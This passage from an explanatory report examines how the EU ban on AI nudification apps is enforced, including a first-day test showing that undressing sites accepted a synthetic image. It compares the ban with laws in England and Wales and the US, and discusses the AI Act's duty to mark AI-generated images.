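National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of ordinary products, are mainly responsible for enforcing the ban (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Two further recitals, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, assign some systems to the European Commission and its AI Office, including those built on a general-purpose model from the same company and those embedded in very large online platforms. The Commission would therefore probably deal with Grok on X, and a national authority would probably deal with a small site that uses somebody else's model.

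The AI Office can inspect a company's premises, require access to a system and impose daily penalties until the company cooperates. These powers work best against a company with offices or assets in Europe, since an anonymous operator elsewhere may ignore them.

On the morning the ban took effect, nine of the ten most-visited undressing sites were still reachable in Germany and Italy. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that the sites had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total. Mantzarlis and his colleague Benjamin Shultz gave ten sites a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

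The sites' main precaution seemed to be asking users to confirm they had consent. A ticked box falls well short of the reliable proof described in recital 12, because the user ticks it, not the person in the picture. According to Bot Mutiny, Shultz said the ban was still working as "a recommendation, rather than a prohibition".

The woman in the test picture did not exist, so undressing her was not itself forbidden, and the sites could claim that they would have treated a real person's photograph differently. Regulators will face the same problem. The claim is hard to believe from sites that advertise undressing, but an authority may need stronger evidence to impose a fine. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how the sites process pictures, or creating a legal way to test the sites with photographs donated for the purpose.

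The first-day results also cannot show whether authorities will act over the following months, but they do show where pressure might work. The sites relied on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and one site's parent platform advertised on Meta. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how such apps reach users. Companies that supply hosting or advertising may have as much influence over these sites as payment firms had over Civitai.

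At least two of the sites sent users' photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The operators are easier to act against, since they supply the complete system and advertise its purpose. Whether Alibaba has any duty depends on the unsettled questions about weights and modification. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann had wanted every app to disclose which model it runs on, which would help authorities trace such connections.

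### Two other approaches: Britain and the United States

The EU ban places duties mainly on those who supply the tools, while the offences in force in England and Wales since February 2026 apply to the person who makes or requests an image. It is a crime to intentionally create a realistic intimate image of an adult who does not consent, unless the maker has a reasonable excuse or reasonably believes that the adult consents. Asking someone else to make such an image is a separate offence, even if nobody makes it. The law is the same whether the offender uses a chatbot, a Space or a checkpoint run at home.

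In the United States, the Take It Down Act punishes people who publish intimate images without consent and requires platforms to remove them. Since 19 May 2026, sites and apps that host users' content have had to offer a complaints process. After a valid request from the person depicted or their representative, the platform has 48 hours to remove the picture and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement. The victim does not need to know which tool made the picture or whether it is AI-generated.

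| | EU ban | Offences in England and Wales | US Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Providers and professional users | Anyone who makes or requests an image | People who publish images, and platforms |
| When it applies | Before and during the supply or use of a system | At the request or the making | When someone publishes or threatens to publish |
| Image kept on a home computer | Not covered | Covered, if the police find out | Not covered unless its owner threatens to publish it |
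| Main weakness | Unclear standard, operators abroad | Depends on finding the offender | Comes after exposure |

The three approaches fill different gaps, so a country could reasonably adopt all of them. A provider's filter can stop a picture from being made, which a removal request or a prosecution cannot do. The English offences apply to home users, and the EU ban does not. The American removal duty works equally well against pictures from open and closed models once they appear on a platform, though a victim has to discover them first.

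### The duty to mark AI-generated images

Article 50(2) of the AI Act separately requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format so that software can detect its origin. This applies whether or not the output is harmful. The rule has covered new systems since 2 August 2026, and providers of older systems had until 2 December to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the lower figure again applies to small companies.

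The marking method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art. Tools that only assist with standard editing, or that do not substantially change the user's material, are exempt. For example, a program must mark a photograph if it adds a person, but not if it only brightens the image. The EU has also published guidelines and a code of practice, which Jarovsky lists among the main resources for companies.

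A curated service can comply by marking each picture before delivery, as OpenAI does. Open-source systems are not exempt from this duty, but their developers have fewer ways to ensure that the mark stays. A developer can supply code that adds metadata or a watermark after generation, but users can run the weights with software that doesn't add either. The developer can also train the model to put a watermark in every image it makes. This watermark is built into the weights, so it remains when users switch software, although later fine-tuning may weaken it.

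The distinction between models and systems creates uncertainty here too. If a download is only a model, the duty to mark images may begin with whoever turns it into a system. A company that builds a portrait app on FLUX and offers it to the public would then have to mark the portraits, while a hobbyist who runs the same weights for personal use would have no such duty.

A mark can help the victim of a fake intimate picture prove that the picture is artificial, and it can help a platform decide a complaint faster. It does not undo the humiliation, since viewers may share the picture even when they know it is fake. A missing mark proves little, because the picture could be a real photograph or could come from a downloaded model that never added one.
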